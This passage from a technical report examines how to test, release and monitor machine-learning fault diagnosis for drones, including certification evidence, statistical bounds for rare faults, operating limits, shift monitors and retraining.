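- faults that occurred naturally on aircraft
- parts with seeded faults on an operational helicopter
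- parts with seeded faults on a test stand.

Dempsey and Brandon say that tests on a stand usually replace evidence from service because of time, cost and safety. They think anyone who relies on a stand must show that the monitoring works comparably well on the aircraft. The FAA's *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft* describes the circular as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. The FAA therefore accepts seeded faults as evidence for helicopter monitoring, but this is not approval of a learned model that diagnoses a drone in flight.

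EASA no longer recognises MG-15 for certifying vibration monitoring. Its replacement, in *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), classes service experience, tests with natural or seeded damage, and trials on rotorcraft as direct evidence, and computer models and good results in other applications as indirect evidence. To grant credit, EASA expects a minimum set of data from dedicated tests, directly applicable service experience or both.

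EASA accepts that testing every part and every type of damage is usually impractical. Applicants can rely on conservative assumptions, but must support them with experience and confirm them during a controlled introduction into service. They should also consider whether they need in-flight data on how aircraft, operating conditions, assembly and maintenance vary. Tests on withheld drone data examine several of these differences.

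### Criteria for release

Before a drone's diagnosis model enters service, an assessor could require the following:

1. The developer separated whole flights before cutting windows, and kept all flights with the same damaged part in one group.
2. The report gives recall and false alarms for each fault and condition, with the number of flights, aircraft and separately damaged parts behind each figure.
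3. Every cell meets a minimum recall that the developer set before testing, with a stricter minimum for faults that can cause a crash.
4. The final test includes an aircraft and a condition that nobody used to train or adjust the model.
5. Real faulty flights support every simulated result that the developer relies on.
6. The operating limits exclude any condition that fails these requirements or has no data.

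Suppose a model must achieve at least 80 per cent recall for a blocked airspeed tube in every weather condition. A model that scores 84 per cent overall but only 40 per cent in cold weather would fail. The developer could train it on cold-weather flights and test it on new ones, or exclude cold weather from its permitted operating conditions.

An assessor should also look for signs that the test was too easy. A report may count thousands of windows without saying how many flights they came from. An accuracy figure may leave out cases the model rejected, or flights the team discarded because the drone behaved oddly. If the score hardly falls in a withheld condition such as wind, the model may be robust, or the flights labelled windy may have taken place in a light breeze.

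Repeated testing on the same withheld flights can gradually inflate a model's scores. If a team tries 30 versions of a model on those flights and releases the best, it has used the flights to choose the model, so that version's score is probably too high. The final version needs to be tested on flights that none of the 30 versions used.

With little extra work, developers can check for shortcuts by training a second model on only the air temperature, battery voltage and time since take-off, none of which should reveal which propeller is chipped. If this model still identifies the damaged propeller much more often than chance, it is using a pattern in the test schedule, and the main model's score may depend on the same pattern.

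## What a limited trial can say about rare and unseen faults

If the delivery drone's model identifies the fault on all three test flights with a blocked airspeed tube, its measured recall is 100 per cent. But a model that identifies only half of all blocked tubes would get the same result one time in eight. Small counts can still support a modest claim if the flights meet certain assumptions.

### How many fault flights a claim needs

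If a model's true recall is r and the test flights are independent, it identifies the fault on all N flights with probability r^N. Solving r^N = 0.05 gives the lowest recall that a perfect score supports with 95 per cent confidence. For 59 flights, this is about 95 per cent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A model with a lower recall would pass all 59 tests less than one time in 20. A perfect score on three flights supports a recall of only 37 per cent.

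Any misses raise the number of flights needed:

| Recall to be shown, with 95% confidence | Flights with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The developer has to set the number of flights in advance. Adding flights after each miss until the total looks good enough would give a weak model several chances to pass.

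If the release rule requires 80 per cent recall for blocked tubes in each of four weather conditions, the developer needs at least 14 flights with a blocked tube in each condition, or 56 in all. With only this minimum, a model must identify all 14 to pass, so the developer will often reject a good one. A model with a true recall of 85 per cent would identify all 14 only about 10 per cent of the time.

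*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the same formula to nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when readings such as temperature leave the safe range. A missed diagnosis corresponds to a failure to shut down the reactor when needed. The paper lists the conditions that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets for such tests. The tests must have the same mix of cases as real operation, they must be independent, and any failure must be detectable. The standard also requires more than 100 tests with no failures, so 59 flights would not be enough.

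Testers who seed a fault know what is broken, so they can easily recognise a miss. Independent results are harder to get in a drone trial, because windows from one flight share the same blade, wind and battery. A model that is right in 59 windows from one flight therefore has only one independent success, which supports a recall of only 5 per cent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor can include doubt about whether the tests are independent in the calculation and still get a cautious bound. For most drone trials, it is simpler to count flights, or to count blades if several flights used the same blade.

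The count also applies to only one version of the model. If the developer retrains the model after a miss, the earlier successes came from the old version. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that, for self-driving cars, field testing alone can rule out new defects after a fix only if the count restarts from zero. The paper accepts that rigorous engineering analysis could justify keeping some of the earlier evidence.

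### Faults that never appear in the trial

Testers can seed a fault 59 times only if they know about it. For faults that have to arise naturally, the trial needs enough flying hours. If a fault arises at a constant average rate λ, the probability of not seeing it in t hours is:

P(not seen) = e^(−λt)

A fault that arises once in 2,000 flight hours has a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in a 500-hour trial, since e^(−500/2,000) = 0.78. If there were 20 faults, each this rare, the trial would miss about 16 of them. Yet a fleet of 50 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would meet each fault about 25 times a year.

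For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the trial would have to last about 6,000 hours, three times the average interval between occurrences. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the same rule to serious taxi crashes in New York. They call the resulting test lengths optimistic because the formula assumes representative testing and random, independent events. One case is also far too few to train or test a model, and collecting 14 natural cases would take about 28,000 hours on average.

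A trial in which a fault never appears is only weak evidence that the fault is rare. If a fault hasn't appeared in 500 hours, its rate could still be as high as once in 167 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. By the formula that Koopman, Kane and Black use, showing with the same confidence that the fault is rarer than once in 2,000 hours would take 6,000 hours if it never occurred, about 9,500 if it occurred once and about 12,600 if it occurred twice.

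### Ten new aircraft or one old one

A constant rate is a fair assumption for bird strikes but a poor one for bearings, which rarely fail when new. For wear, engineers often use the Weibull model, in which the probability that a part has developed the fault by age t is:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The scale η is the age by which 63 per cent of parts have the fault. The risk of the fault stays constant with age if the shape β is 1, rises if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1. Suppose a motor fault has a shape of 3 and a scale of 1,500 hours, and consider two trials of 500 hours each.

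In the first trial, ten new aircraft fly 50 hours each. For one aircraft, (50/1,500)³ is 0.000037, so the chance that any of the ten shows the fault is about 0.04 per cent. In the second, a single aircraft flies all 500 hours. Here (500/1,500)³ is 0.037, and the chance is about 3.6 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher. Readers cannot see this difference if a report gives only "500 flight hours". The constant-rate formula does not show it either, because with the same average life of about 1,340 hours, it gives a 31 per cent chance of seeing the fault in both trials.

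Neither trial is likely to reveal the fault, so the developer has to start with older parts. If ten aircraft carry motors that have already run for 1,000 hours without the fault, flying each one for 50 more hours gives a 37 per cent chance of seeing it, for the same total of 500 trial hours. The old motors can come from an endurance rig or another fleet, though running on a rig may wear them differently from flight.

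A trial of many new aircraft is sometimes better than a trial of one much-flown aircraft. It is more likely to find assembly errors, which tend to show up early, and it includes more variation between airframes. The result for wear also depends on the assumed shape. With a shape of 2, the chances in the two trials would be about 1.1 and 10.5 per cent. A new motor seldom has enough history to determine which shape is right. For corrosion, flight hours are the wrong measure of age, because corrosion continues while the drone is in storage.

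### How much of the failure profile is still unseen

The methods above need a particular fault to ask about. The Good-Turing estimate, which came out of Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma ciphers, covers the faults that nobody has named. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to automated software testing and gives the formula:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet similar to the delivery drone has recorded 40 natural faults: 15 chipped blades, 9 loose connectors, 6 rough bearings, 4 wet airspeed hoses and 6 other kinds that each occurred once. The next fault then has about a 6/40, or 15 per cent, chance of being of a new kind.

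Of the 40 faults in the records, 34 are of a kind that also appears among the other 39. The remaining six are each the only one of their kind, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The next fault is in nearly the same position relative to the records as each of these 40 is to the other 39, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 6 in 40.

The delivery drone's developer expects about ten faults per 1,000 hours, so if 15 per cent were of a new kind, one would occur roughly every 670 hours. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking a similar measure for self-driving cars, surprises per hour of testing, and expecting about the same rate just after release. This works only if people look for surprises, including those that did no harm.

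With 40 cases the estimate is rough. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true figure averaged 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of the samples.

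According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error is at most 0.6179/n whatever the true distribution. For 40 faults, that allows a typical error of up to 12 percentage points. A guaranteed limit is much weaker. The formula that Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove for any distribution puts the upper limit at:

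0.15 + (1 + √2) × √(ln 80/40) = 0.95

So the developer can be confident only that the chance of a new kind of fault is below 95 per cent, a limit too high to be useful. With 4,000 faults and the same share of single cases, the limit would fall to 23 per cent. The 15 per cent estimate is still a better guess than zero, which a developer implicitly assumes by treating the fault list as complete.

Seeded faults must stay out of the count because testers choose how often each one occurs. If they seeded every fault on their list twice, no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero, even if the list omitted half the faults that occur in service. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas exclude curated lists of software defects for the same reason, because a list with one entry per defect doesn't show how many users encountered each one. Most drone trials will have too few natural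 faults for the method, since the delivery drone would take about 4,000 hours to produce 40. Maintenance records from a similar fleet are a more realistic source.

The estimate also holds only for the conditions that produced the cases. *STADS* compares this limit to an ecologist's net, which cannot catch anything smaller than its mesh. If all 40 faults arose between April and September, the 15 per cent applies to more summer flying and does not cover icing. Faults that nobody notices, such as a small chip that the flight controller masks, are missed in any season. The estimate also depends on how the kinds of fault are defined. If two of the wet hoses turn out to be leaking hoses with different causes, there are two more single cases and the estimate rises to 20 per cent. The developer should therefore define the kinds before counting, so that they match the distinctions the model has to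 make.

### Carrying a test result to another fault mix

Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 60 independent test flights, in the original trial mix of 42 damaged propellers, 15 motor faults and 3 blocked tubes. If faults in service had the same mix, this result would support a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. But the developer expects half of all service faults to be blocked tubes, and only three of the test flights had one.

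Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for this situation. Let n_i be the number of tests with fault i, p_i its share in service and q_i the model's unknown miss rate for it. If there were no misses, the miss rates that the tests leave open satisfy approximately:

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α)

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 3.0. A fault with many tests can have only a small miss rate, because a larger one would probably have shown up. The worst case concentrates the model's hidden weakness in the fault with the most service cases per test, so the overall miss rate is at most:

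ln(1/α) × the largest p_i/n_i

| Fault | Test flights | Share in service | Share per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller damage | 42 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Motor fault | 15 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| Blocked airspeed tube | 3 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

The bound is 3.0 × 0.167, or 50 per cent, ten times the figure for the trial mix. Bishop and Povyakalo also express such a loss as a smaller number of relevant tests. By that measure, the 60 flights are equivalent to only six flights in the service mix.

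The formula is conservative, especially when the decisive fault has few tests. For the drone, three successes in three tests are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent for blocked tubes. Because these are half of all faults, an exact calculation gives an overall miss rate of up to 32 per cent. By either calculation, a perfect score on 60 flights doesn't come close to supporting 95 per cent recall on the coast.

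The developer can fix this by adding tests where the ratio is highest. With 27 more tube flights and 3 more motor flights, all without a miss, the bound for the service mix returns to 5 per cent. The developer can also allow for not knowing the mix. Under the ranges estimated earlier for the three fault rates, propeller damage could make up at most 57 per cent of faults, motor faults 71 per cent and blocked tubes 77 per cent. A set of 42 propeller, 43 motor and 47 tube flights, again without a miss, would keep the bound at 5 per cent anywhere within those ranges. Flying 132 tests instead of 60 is expensive but possible, and the developer would not have to establish which mix is right.

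The bound on the probability of failure is most sensitive to a wrong guess about how often rare cases occur. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests include six of a type expected to make up 0.2 per cent of demands. If its true share is 10 percentage points higher, the bound grows 51-fold, from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent. With 300 extra tests of that type, the bound would at worst slightly more than double.

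All this assumes that only the mix changes. If real ice leaves a different signature from the testers' blockage, the three successes don't count as evidence about real blocked tubes. The bound also treats any untested fault, or untested combination of fault and weather, as one that the model always misses. Because the delivery drone's original table had empty cells, even a perfect trial could not have supported an overall recall above 36 per cent.

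The bound requires a test without misses. If there are misses, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight existing results so that each class counts according to its modelled share of operation. The assurance company DNV describes a method that also changes which tests are run in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method first searches for conditions in which a system is likely to fail, tests those more often, then weights the results back to normal operation. DNV reports tighter bounds than with ordinary random testing in two case studies, one of them a quadcopter that had to stay within a safe range of heights, but says the guarantee depends on assuming the right operating distribution. With few flights, the weights can make a result unstable. A single missed tube among the 60 flights gives a raw miss rate of 1.7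 per cent, but 17 per cent when weighted to the service mix.

### The heavy-tail objection

Philip Koopman has argued for years that testing a self-driving car and fixing the problems found is not enough to make it safe. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he describes a "heavy tail" of events that are each too rare to appear in the training data but so numerous that together they matter. His evidence comes from roads, but two invented drone fleets show how the argument would apply to aircraft faults.

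Suppose two fleets each encounter an unfamiliar fault once in 1,000 hours. The first fleet has five kinds of unfamiliar fault, each occurring once in 5,000 hours. The second has 1,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million hours. After 5,000 hours, each developer has seen about five faults and trained the model on them. The first developer has probably covered three of the five kinds. The second has covered five of the 1,000, so unfamiliar faults will keep occurring at 99.5 per cent of the original rate.

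A Good-Turing count would at least show the second developer that unseen faults are likely, because nearly every unfamiliar fault would be the only one of its kind. It offers no way to reduce that likelihood. Koopman, Kane and Black add that rare events can arrive together, as when one storm affects every vehicle in a region. A delivery fleet on one stretch of coast would be exposed to this, so even a correct average rate would be a misleading guide to its worst day.

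Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, give a bound that shows what would help. A kind of fault with rate λ is still unseen after t hours with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected rate of surprises. This is greatest when λ = 1/t. For N kinds, the expected rate of surprises is therefore at most:

N/(e × t)

They derived the bound for software with a fixed number of faults, each of which disappears once found. For a drone, the equivalent is a fault that the model can diagnose once the developer has seen it. If there were 20 unlisted kinds of fault, 5,000 flight hours would limit surprises to an average of one in about 680 hours. If there were 1,000, the limit would be one in 14 hours, which is too weak to be useful. Doubling the flight hours would only halve the maximum rate, so the bound depends heavily on N,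 the number of unlisted kinds, which developers cannot get from a flight log.

Engineers can learn something about N from the aircraft itself, because a failure modes and effects analysis works through a finite list of parts. The analysis can show that ice can block an airspeed tube before the aircraft has flown through a winter. Testers can then seed the faults it identifies, however rare they are. Koopman and Wagner found that deliberately corrupting the inputs of autonomous vehicles often exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed. Even *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of the objection, accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations helps.

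Many causes also share an effect. A cracked mount, a failing winding and a loose connector can all reduce one rotor's thrust, and if the aircraft should land in each case, the model may not need an example of every cause. There are probably far fewer rare effects that matter for the next minute of flight than rare causes, although a maintenance team would still want to know the cause.

This reply is convincing for parts with well-understood physics. But an analysis does not show how often faults occur, and it can miss faults that people cause, such as the police drone's unlocked arm.

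## Limiting, monitoring and updating a released model

Some gaps in the data usually remain when a drone is ready for release. Suppose the delivery drone's developer excludes cold and wet weather from the release. The trial data also contain no faults in winds above 9 metres a second, with payloads above 2 kilograms or on motors with more than 300 hours of use. The developer can turn each of these gaps into an operating limit, provided the aircraft or its operator can detect when the aircraft is close to that limit.

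### Limits and how to enforce them

| Limit | How to check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 °C | Thermometer in the outside air | Warm electronics nearby raise the reading |
| No rain | Weather radar and forecast before take-off | A shower develops on the route |
| Wind of at most 9 metres a second | Airspeed compared with speed over the ground | A blocked airspeed tube corrupts the estimate |
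| Payload of at most 2 kilograms | Scale at the base | The load is light enough but off-centre |
| At most 300 motor hours | Counter tied to each motor's serial number | A technician swaps motors without updating the record |

A limit written only in a manual is easy to break, as in the Poole crash, where police flew in gusts beyond the manufacturer's suggested limits. The autopilot should prevent takeoff outside the limits and turn the aircraft back before it reaches one in flight. For temperature, when to turn back depends on how fast the air can cool. Suppose a drone needs ten minutes to get home, the temperature along the route can fall by 6 °C an hour, and the thermometer can be wrong by 1 °C. To be sure of staying above a 5 °C limit, the drone has to turn back when the thermometer reads about 7 °C.

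A winged drone can estimate the wind from its airspeed, but a blocked airspeed tube, one of the faults the model is meant to diagnose, could make that estimate wrong. The autopilot could then fly the drone beyond the wind limit, in conditions where no one has tested the diagnosis. A second source of wind data, such as a weather station at the base, would reduce this risk.

### When the model declines to answer

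Even within the limits, the model will sometimes reject a reading, and the autopilot must still decide how to respond. If it keeps flying, a rejected fault is as dangerous as a missed one, but landing after every rejection would mean landing many healthy drones too. At the setting that gave 33.6 per cent recall, the Singapore ensemble rejected every healthy sample.

Some rejections are unnecessary because the uncertainty doesn't affect the right response. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to a fault in motor 3, 45 per cent to damage on propeller 3 and 5 per cent to a healthy drone. The entropy is 0.86, so the model would reject the reading if the entropy limit were 0.5. But if the drone should land for either fault, the probability that it should land is 95 per cent. The developer can add up the probabilities of all faults that need the same response and apply the confidence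 limit to the total. This works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

When there isn't enough evidence to support any particular response, the autopilot could slow down, avoid steep turns and stay within reach of a landing site. It could then land if a simple independent check, such as whether a motor is running at its maximum, also indicates a problem.

Waiting for a confident diagnosis uses time the aircraft may need to land. Suppose a drone flies at 60 metres and descends at 3 metres a second, so landing takes 20 seconds. If a fault leads to loss of control 45 seconds after its first sign, 25 seconds remain for the diagnosis, enough for three eight-second windows. If each window has a 33.6 per cent chance of producing an accepted diagnosis, the chance of getting none in time is 0.664³, or 29 per cent. This assumes the windows are independent, but a gust or manoeuvre that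 makes one hard to interpret will often do the same to the next. The developer should therefore set a deadline for each serious fault and count a correct diagnosis after the deadline as a miss.

### A monitor for gradual change

Operating limits catch only the changes that somebody chose to measure. A shift monitor looks for any lasting change in the data. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built one on a simple idea: if nothing has changed, no program can reliably tell a new flight from an old one. Applied to a drone fleet, it would work like this:

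1. The developer sets aside some of the old flights and trains a small neural network to tell earlier flights from later ones among the rest.
2. After each new flight, the program pairs a sample from it with a sample from one of the flights set aside, in random order.
3. The network predicts which of the two is newer.
4. A running score, which starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.46 if the prediction is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong.
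5. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 100.
6. The new flight joins the later examples, and the network trains a little more.

The correctness of the prediction is the measure of strangeness. An ordinary new flight gives the network nothing to work with, so it is right half the time. The average multiplier is then (1.46 + 0.54)/2 = 1, and the score has no tendency to grow. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The exact formula after n flights, S of them predicted correctly, is:

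score = e^S / [(1 + e)/2]^n

If nothing has changed, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching the alarm limit of 100, however long the monitor runs. The reasoning is the same as for a fair gambling game. If 1,000 gamblers each start with £1 and stop if they reach £100, they still have £1,000 between them on average, so on average no more than ten can have reached £100. Raising the limit to 1,000 would lower the maximum chance of a false alarm to 0.1 per cent but would delay alarms about real changes.

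The guarantee covers only false alarms. With these multipliers, the score takes at least 13 correct predictions to reach 100. If the network is right 80 per cent of the time, the alarm comes after roughly 26 flights. If it is right less than about 62 per cent of the time, the score tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably miss the change altogether.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. They trained on morning and afternoon images, then supplied evening images in chronological order, one from each taxi run. Over 100 trials, they compared the monitor with an older martingale monitor, which measures strangeness as the distance from a new example to the nearest old one, and with a version of the older monitor using features from a trained network.

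| Monitor | Average runs before an alarm | Shifts missed in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 |
| Older martingale monitor | 161.18 | 34 |
| Older monitor with learned features | 37.44 | 1 |

An average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have recognised the evening images almost at once. In 300 trials with no shift, the recency monitor raised two false alarms (0.67 per cent). In a physical test, a small robot repeatedly docked with a target, and the researchers covered a little more of the target after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

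The method counts whole flights, so it cannot save an aircraft already in the air. Luo and colleagues intend it for decisions about later flights, and for changes that are gradual relative to the number of robots in use. A fleet of 50 drones could complete 13 flights in a morning, while a single survey drone might take two weeks to complete as many.

### Speed and false alarms in newer tests

The 2022 taxiing test compared the recency monitor with only two alternatives. A more recent comparison covers a wider set of tools but not martingale monitors. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source toolkits on aerial photographs. They trained image classifiers on one collection of photographs and then switched to others. The switch reduced one classifier's accuracy from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent, so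 there was a real problem to detect.

Some of the tools compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data. They generally detected more shifts with larger windows, although one test did well even with 16 images. Other tools judge each image separately. They took about 0.15 to 4 milliseconds per image but separated familiar images from shifted ones poorly. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, they also raised false alarms on 83 to 88 per cent of the familiar ones.

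Window tests look like the better choice for a fleet, but Almansour and Tonguz timed only the calculation, not the wait for the window to fill, which takes far longer if each entry is a flight. They also scored the window tests by the share of shifted windows detected, which does not count false alarms. None of the data contained aircraft faults, so the study does not show which tool would detect a worn motor.

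### What an alarm means

A shift alarm on a drone fleet may mean new weather, harmless ageing, a fault or some combination of these. The 1 per cent guarantee applies only if nothing has changed, but motors wear and seasons change for every fleet. Over a year, most alarms will therefore probably reflect a real change, and many will need no repair.

Using several monitors together can narrow down the cause. Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on the camera images of a simulated taxiing aircraft and another on the resulting estimates of its deviation from the centreline. Across 100 repetitions, the right monitor responded every time, after an average of 15 samples when the camera was degraded and 22 at a new airport. They report results for each change separately, but not for both together.

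A drone developer could use one monitor for air temperature and wind and another for the difference between measured motor speeds and those expected in that weather. The developer could also compare alarms across drones. If every drone on the coast triggers an alarm in the same week, weather is the likely cause, but if only one does, a technician should inspect it. Neither pattern is conclusive. For example, a faulty batch of batteries could also affect the whole fleet at once.

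An alarm that the weather could explain may still indicate a fault. A cold front changes the readings of healthy drones, but it also makes airspeed tubes more likely to freeze. An operator who dismisses every alarm on the first icy morning will also dismiss any caused by real faults.

### Early signs of lost stability

Some monitors work without a list of faults because they measure how well the aircraft copes, whatever the cause. Researchers at Delft University of Technology published three studies of such monitors in 2026. The studies rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches instability.

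The effect appears in the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. If half of a disturbance disappears between one reading and the next, an eighth is left after three readings, and the autocorrelation is about 0.5. If only a tenth disappears each time, 73 per cent is left after three readings, and the autocorrelation is about 0.9. A value that rises towards 1 is a warning because it means disturbances are taking longer to fade.

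van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, looked for this in a small autonomous quadcopter with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to one propeller. It hovered, flew circles and moved between the corners of a box indoors, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The team completed 247 flights of about a minute each. From each rotor's speed they subtracted a very short moving average to remove slow trends, then calculated the autocorrelation over 0.6 seconds at a time.

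The values rose with damage, but only slightly at low levels. A typical value from a flight with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from a healthy flight in 59 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. With 15 per cent damage, this rose to 76 per cent. The team counted each of the four rotors separately, so 50 healthy flights supplied 200 values. Rotors on the same flight share the same air and battery, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent values would provide. However, the analysis left out flights that ended in a crash, and those would probably have shown the effect most clearly.

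Wind also raised the values. At 10 per cent damage, the team found it hard to tell lost stability from the effect of the wind, though 15 per cent damage still stood out. Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not identify the cause or how far the aircraft is from instability. It also needs a healthy reference, and they calculated it after the flights rather than on board.

The measure captures how dangerous a fault is to a particular aircraft, which a fault label cannot. With its original control software, the quadcopter consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, while a similar one with different software could still hover at 55 per cent. "Damaged propeller" would be the correct diagnosis for both, but 30 per cent damage would be much more dangerous for the first.

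van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, found that the result depends on what the drone is doing. They flew another small quadcopter with one rotor's thrust reduced by about 14.5 or 21.5 per cent, five times in each condition. In a hover, the smaller loss looked the same as healthy flight and became visible only in fast figures of eight. The larger loss was already visible in a hover. In the figures of eight, it led to three crashes, and the drone made uncontrolled climbs in the other two flights. A delivery drone in gentle cruise could therefore hide a weakness until a gust or a sharp turn exposes it. A short, brisk manoeuvre over open ground after take-off might reveal it earlier, although nobody in these studies tested such a check.

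In the third study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) predicted loss of control up to 0.9 seconds ahead, using data from four quadcopters and 91 real losses of control. The method can work without any examples of lost control, which are expensive to collect. Most of the evidence comes from intact drones that the testers made unstable with a very fast spin, so it is not a test of fault diagnosis. A warning of 0.9 seconds may be long enough for a flight controller to change its commands, but it is far too short for the drone to land.

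The method does not help when a blade snaps without warning, because it needs the aircraft to approach instability gradually or in steps. The Delft team presents it as an addition to fault diagnosis, not a replacement. Other monitors that work without a fault list have similar limits. The monitor in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* learns what normal steering commands look like. It flagged trouble an average of 46 seconds before a simulated drone came within a metre of an obstacle, but between 11 and 36 per cent of the unsafe situations had no clear warning sign in the commands.

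### Leaving the diagnosis to specialists

The Royal Navy uses its Aircraft Data Analysis and Readiness Tool (ADART) to search the health records of crewed helicopters for unusual behaviour. The tool can flag this behaviour before a reading crosses a fixed alarm threshold. According to Naval Today, it does not diagnose faults, and qualified specialists remain responsible for maintenance decisions.

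The company Tonic Analytics has been developing ADART with 1710 Naval Air Squadron since 2022. ADART became operational within the squadron in 2026, after major software changes in 2025, and a vibration team at the Yeovilton air station is evaluating it further. There is little public evidence that it works. In one past incident with a Wildcat helicopter, engineers could see abnormal behaviour in the data before the main event, but they knew where to look, and the report gives no count of false alarms across ordinary flights. Planned additions include alerts for faulty cables and accelerometers, which would help engineers distinguish sensor faults from faults in the helicopter.

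This division of work suits helicopters that return to a base with engineers. A drone ten minutes from home can't wait for a specialist, so it needs to take simple protective actions itself. The specialist can find the cause of the fault after it lands.

### Introducing the drone to a new climate

Specialists are also useful when an operator wants to widen a limit. Suppose the delivery drone has flown safely through a summer and the operator now wants to fly it in the cold. The developer could introduce cold-weather flights in stages, with rules written before the first one. The figures in this example are invented.

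| Stage | Conditions | Role of the model | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 5 °C, dry, pilot watching | Records its diagnoses, and nobody acts on them | 14 blocked tubes, all identified in time; under 1 false alarm per 100 flights |
| 2 | The same | Advises the pilot, who decides | The same result on 14 new cases |
| 3 | The same, without a pilot watching | Can order a landing | Continued inspections find no fall in recall |
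| 4 | Below −2 °C, pilot watching again | Records only | Stage 1 evidence, collected again in the colder range |

The requirement of 14 cases comes from the earlier calculation for 80 per cent recall. The fleet would need about 1,000 hours in the cold to collect them at the best estimate of how often tubes freeze, and about 5,000 at the low end of the estimated range. If winter ends first, the limit stays unchanged. Fourteen successes with blocked tubes are no reason to trust the model on motor faults in the cold, which need a separate count of cases.

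The hardest part of monitoring is getting true labels. If technicians inspect only the parts that the model flags, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. Suppose the model reports propeller damage after 20 of 2,000 flights and technicians confirm 12 cases. With no other inspections, the model appears to have detected every damaged propeller. If technicians also inspect propellers after 200 of the other flights, chosen at random, and find two damaged ones, that implies about 20 missed cases among the 1,980 unflagged flights. The model's estimated recall is then 12/32, or about 38 per cent.

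Two cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 83 per cent. But the random checks have shown that the apparent 100 per cent is much too high, and more checks would narrow the range. The technicians should write down their own diagnosis before they learn the model's.

Inspection doesn't work for ice, which may melt before the drone reaches the workshop. During the first stages, the drone could keep the second, heated airspeed tube from the cold-weather trials. A lasting difference between the two readings would show when the unheated tube froze. The autopilot would fly on the heated tube's reading, so a missed diagnosis would mean a lost data point but wouldn't cause a crash.

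### Why retraining is not proof of safety

When the model misses a fault in service, the natural response is to add the case to the training data and release a new version. Engineers call this cycle of flying, finding a problem and correcting it "fly-fix-fly". *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, which is about self-driving cars, accepts that the cycle can improve safety, especially in a carefully engineered system that was nearly right to begin with, but objects to using it as proof that the system is safe. If a developer can dismiss every past failure because the problem has since been fixed, no number of failures would count against the system.

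To deserve that credit, the developer would have to show that the fix removed the true cause, which is difficult after retraining. Suppose the model misses a frozen tube over the sea and, after retraining, identifies it correctly from the same recording. It may have learned the signature of ice, or that steady flight over water means a blocked tube. The developer can't tell which from the old recording, but could by testing the model on new cases of ice over land and healthy flights over water.

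Retraining can also cause new errors. All the diagnoses depend on the same internal weights, so an adjustment that makes the model quicker to report a blocked tube may make it slower to report a weak motor.

The tests to repeat depend on what the developer changed:

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Every diagnosis | Recall for every fault and condition, false alarms, rejections and delay, plus new cases of the corrected fault |
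| New confidence or alarm limit | Decisions, but not the model's probabilities | The same scores, recalculated from stored outputs on flights that nobody used to choose the limit |
| New flight-control software | Fault signatures and the aircraft's response | Healthy flights and seeded faults in the air |
| New propeller, battery or sensor | Healthy readings and some fault signatures | Healthy flights, then seeded faults that involve the new part |

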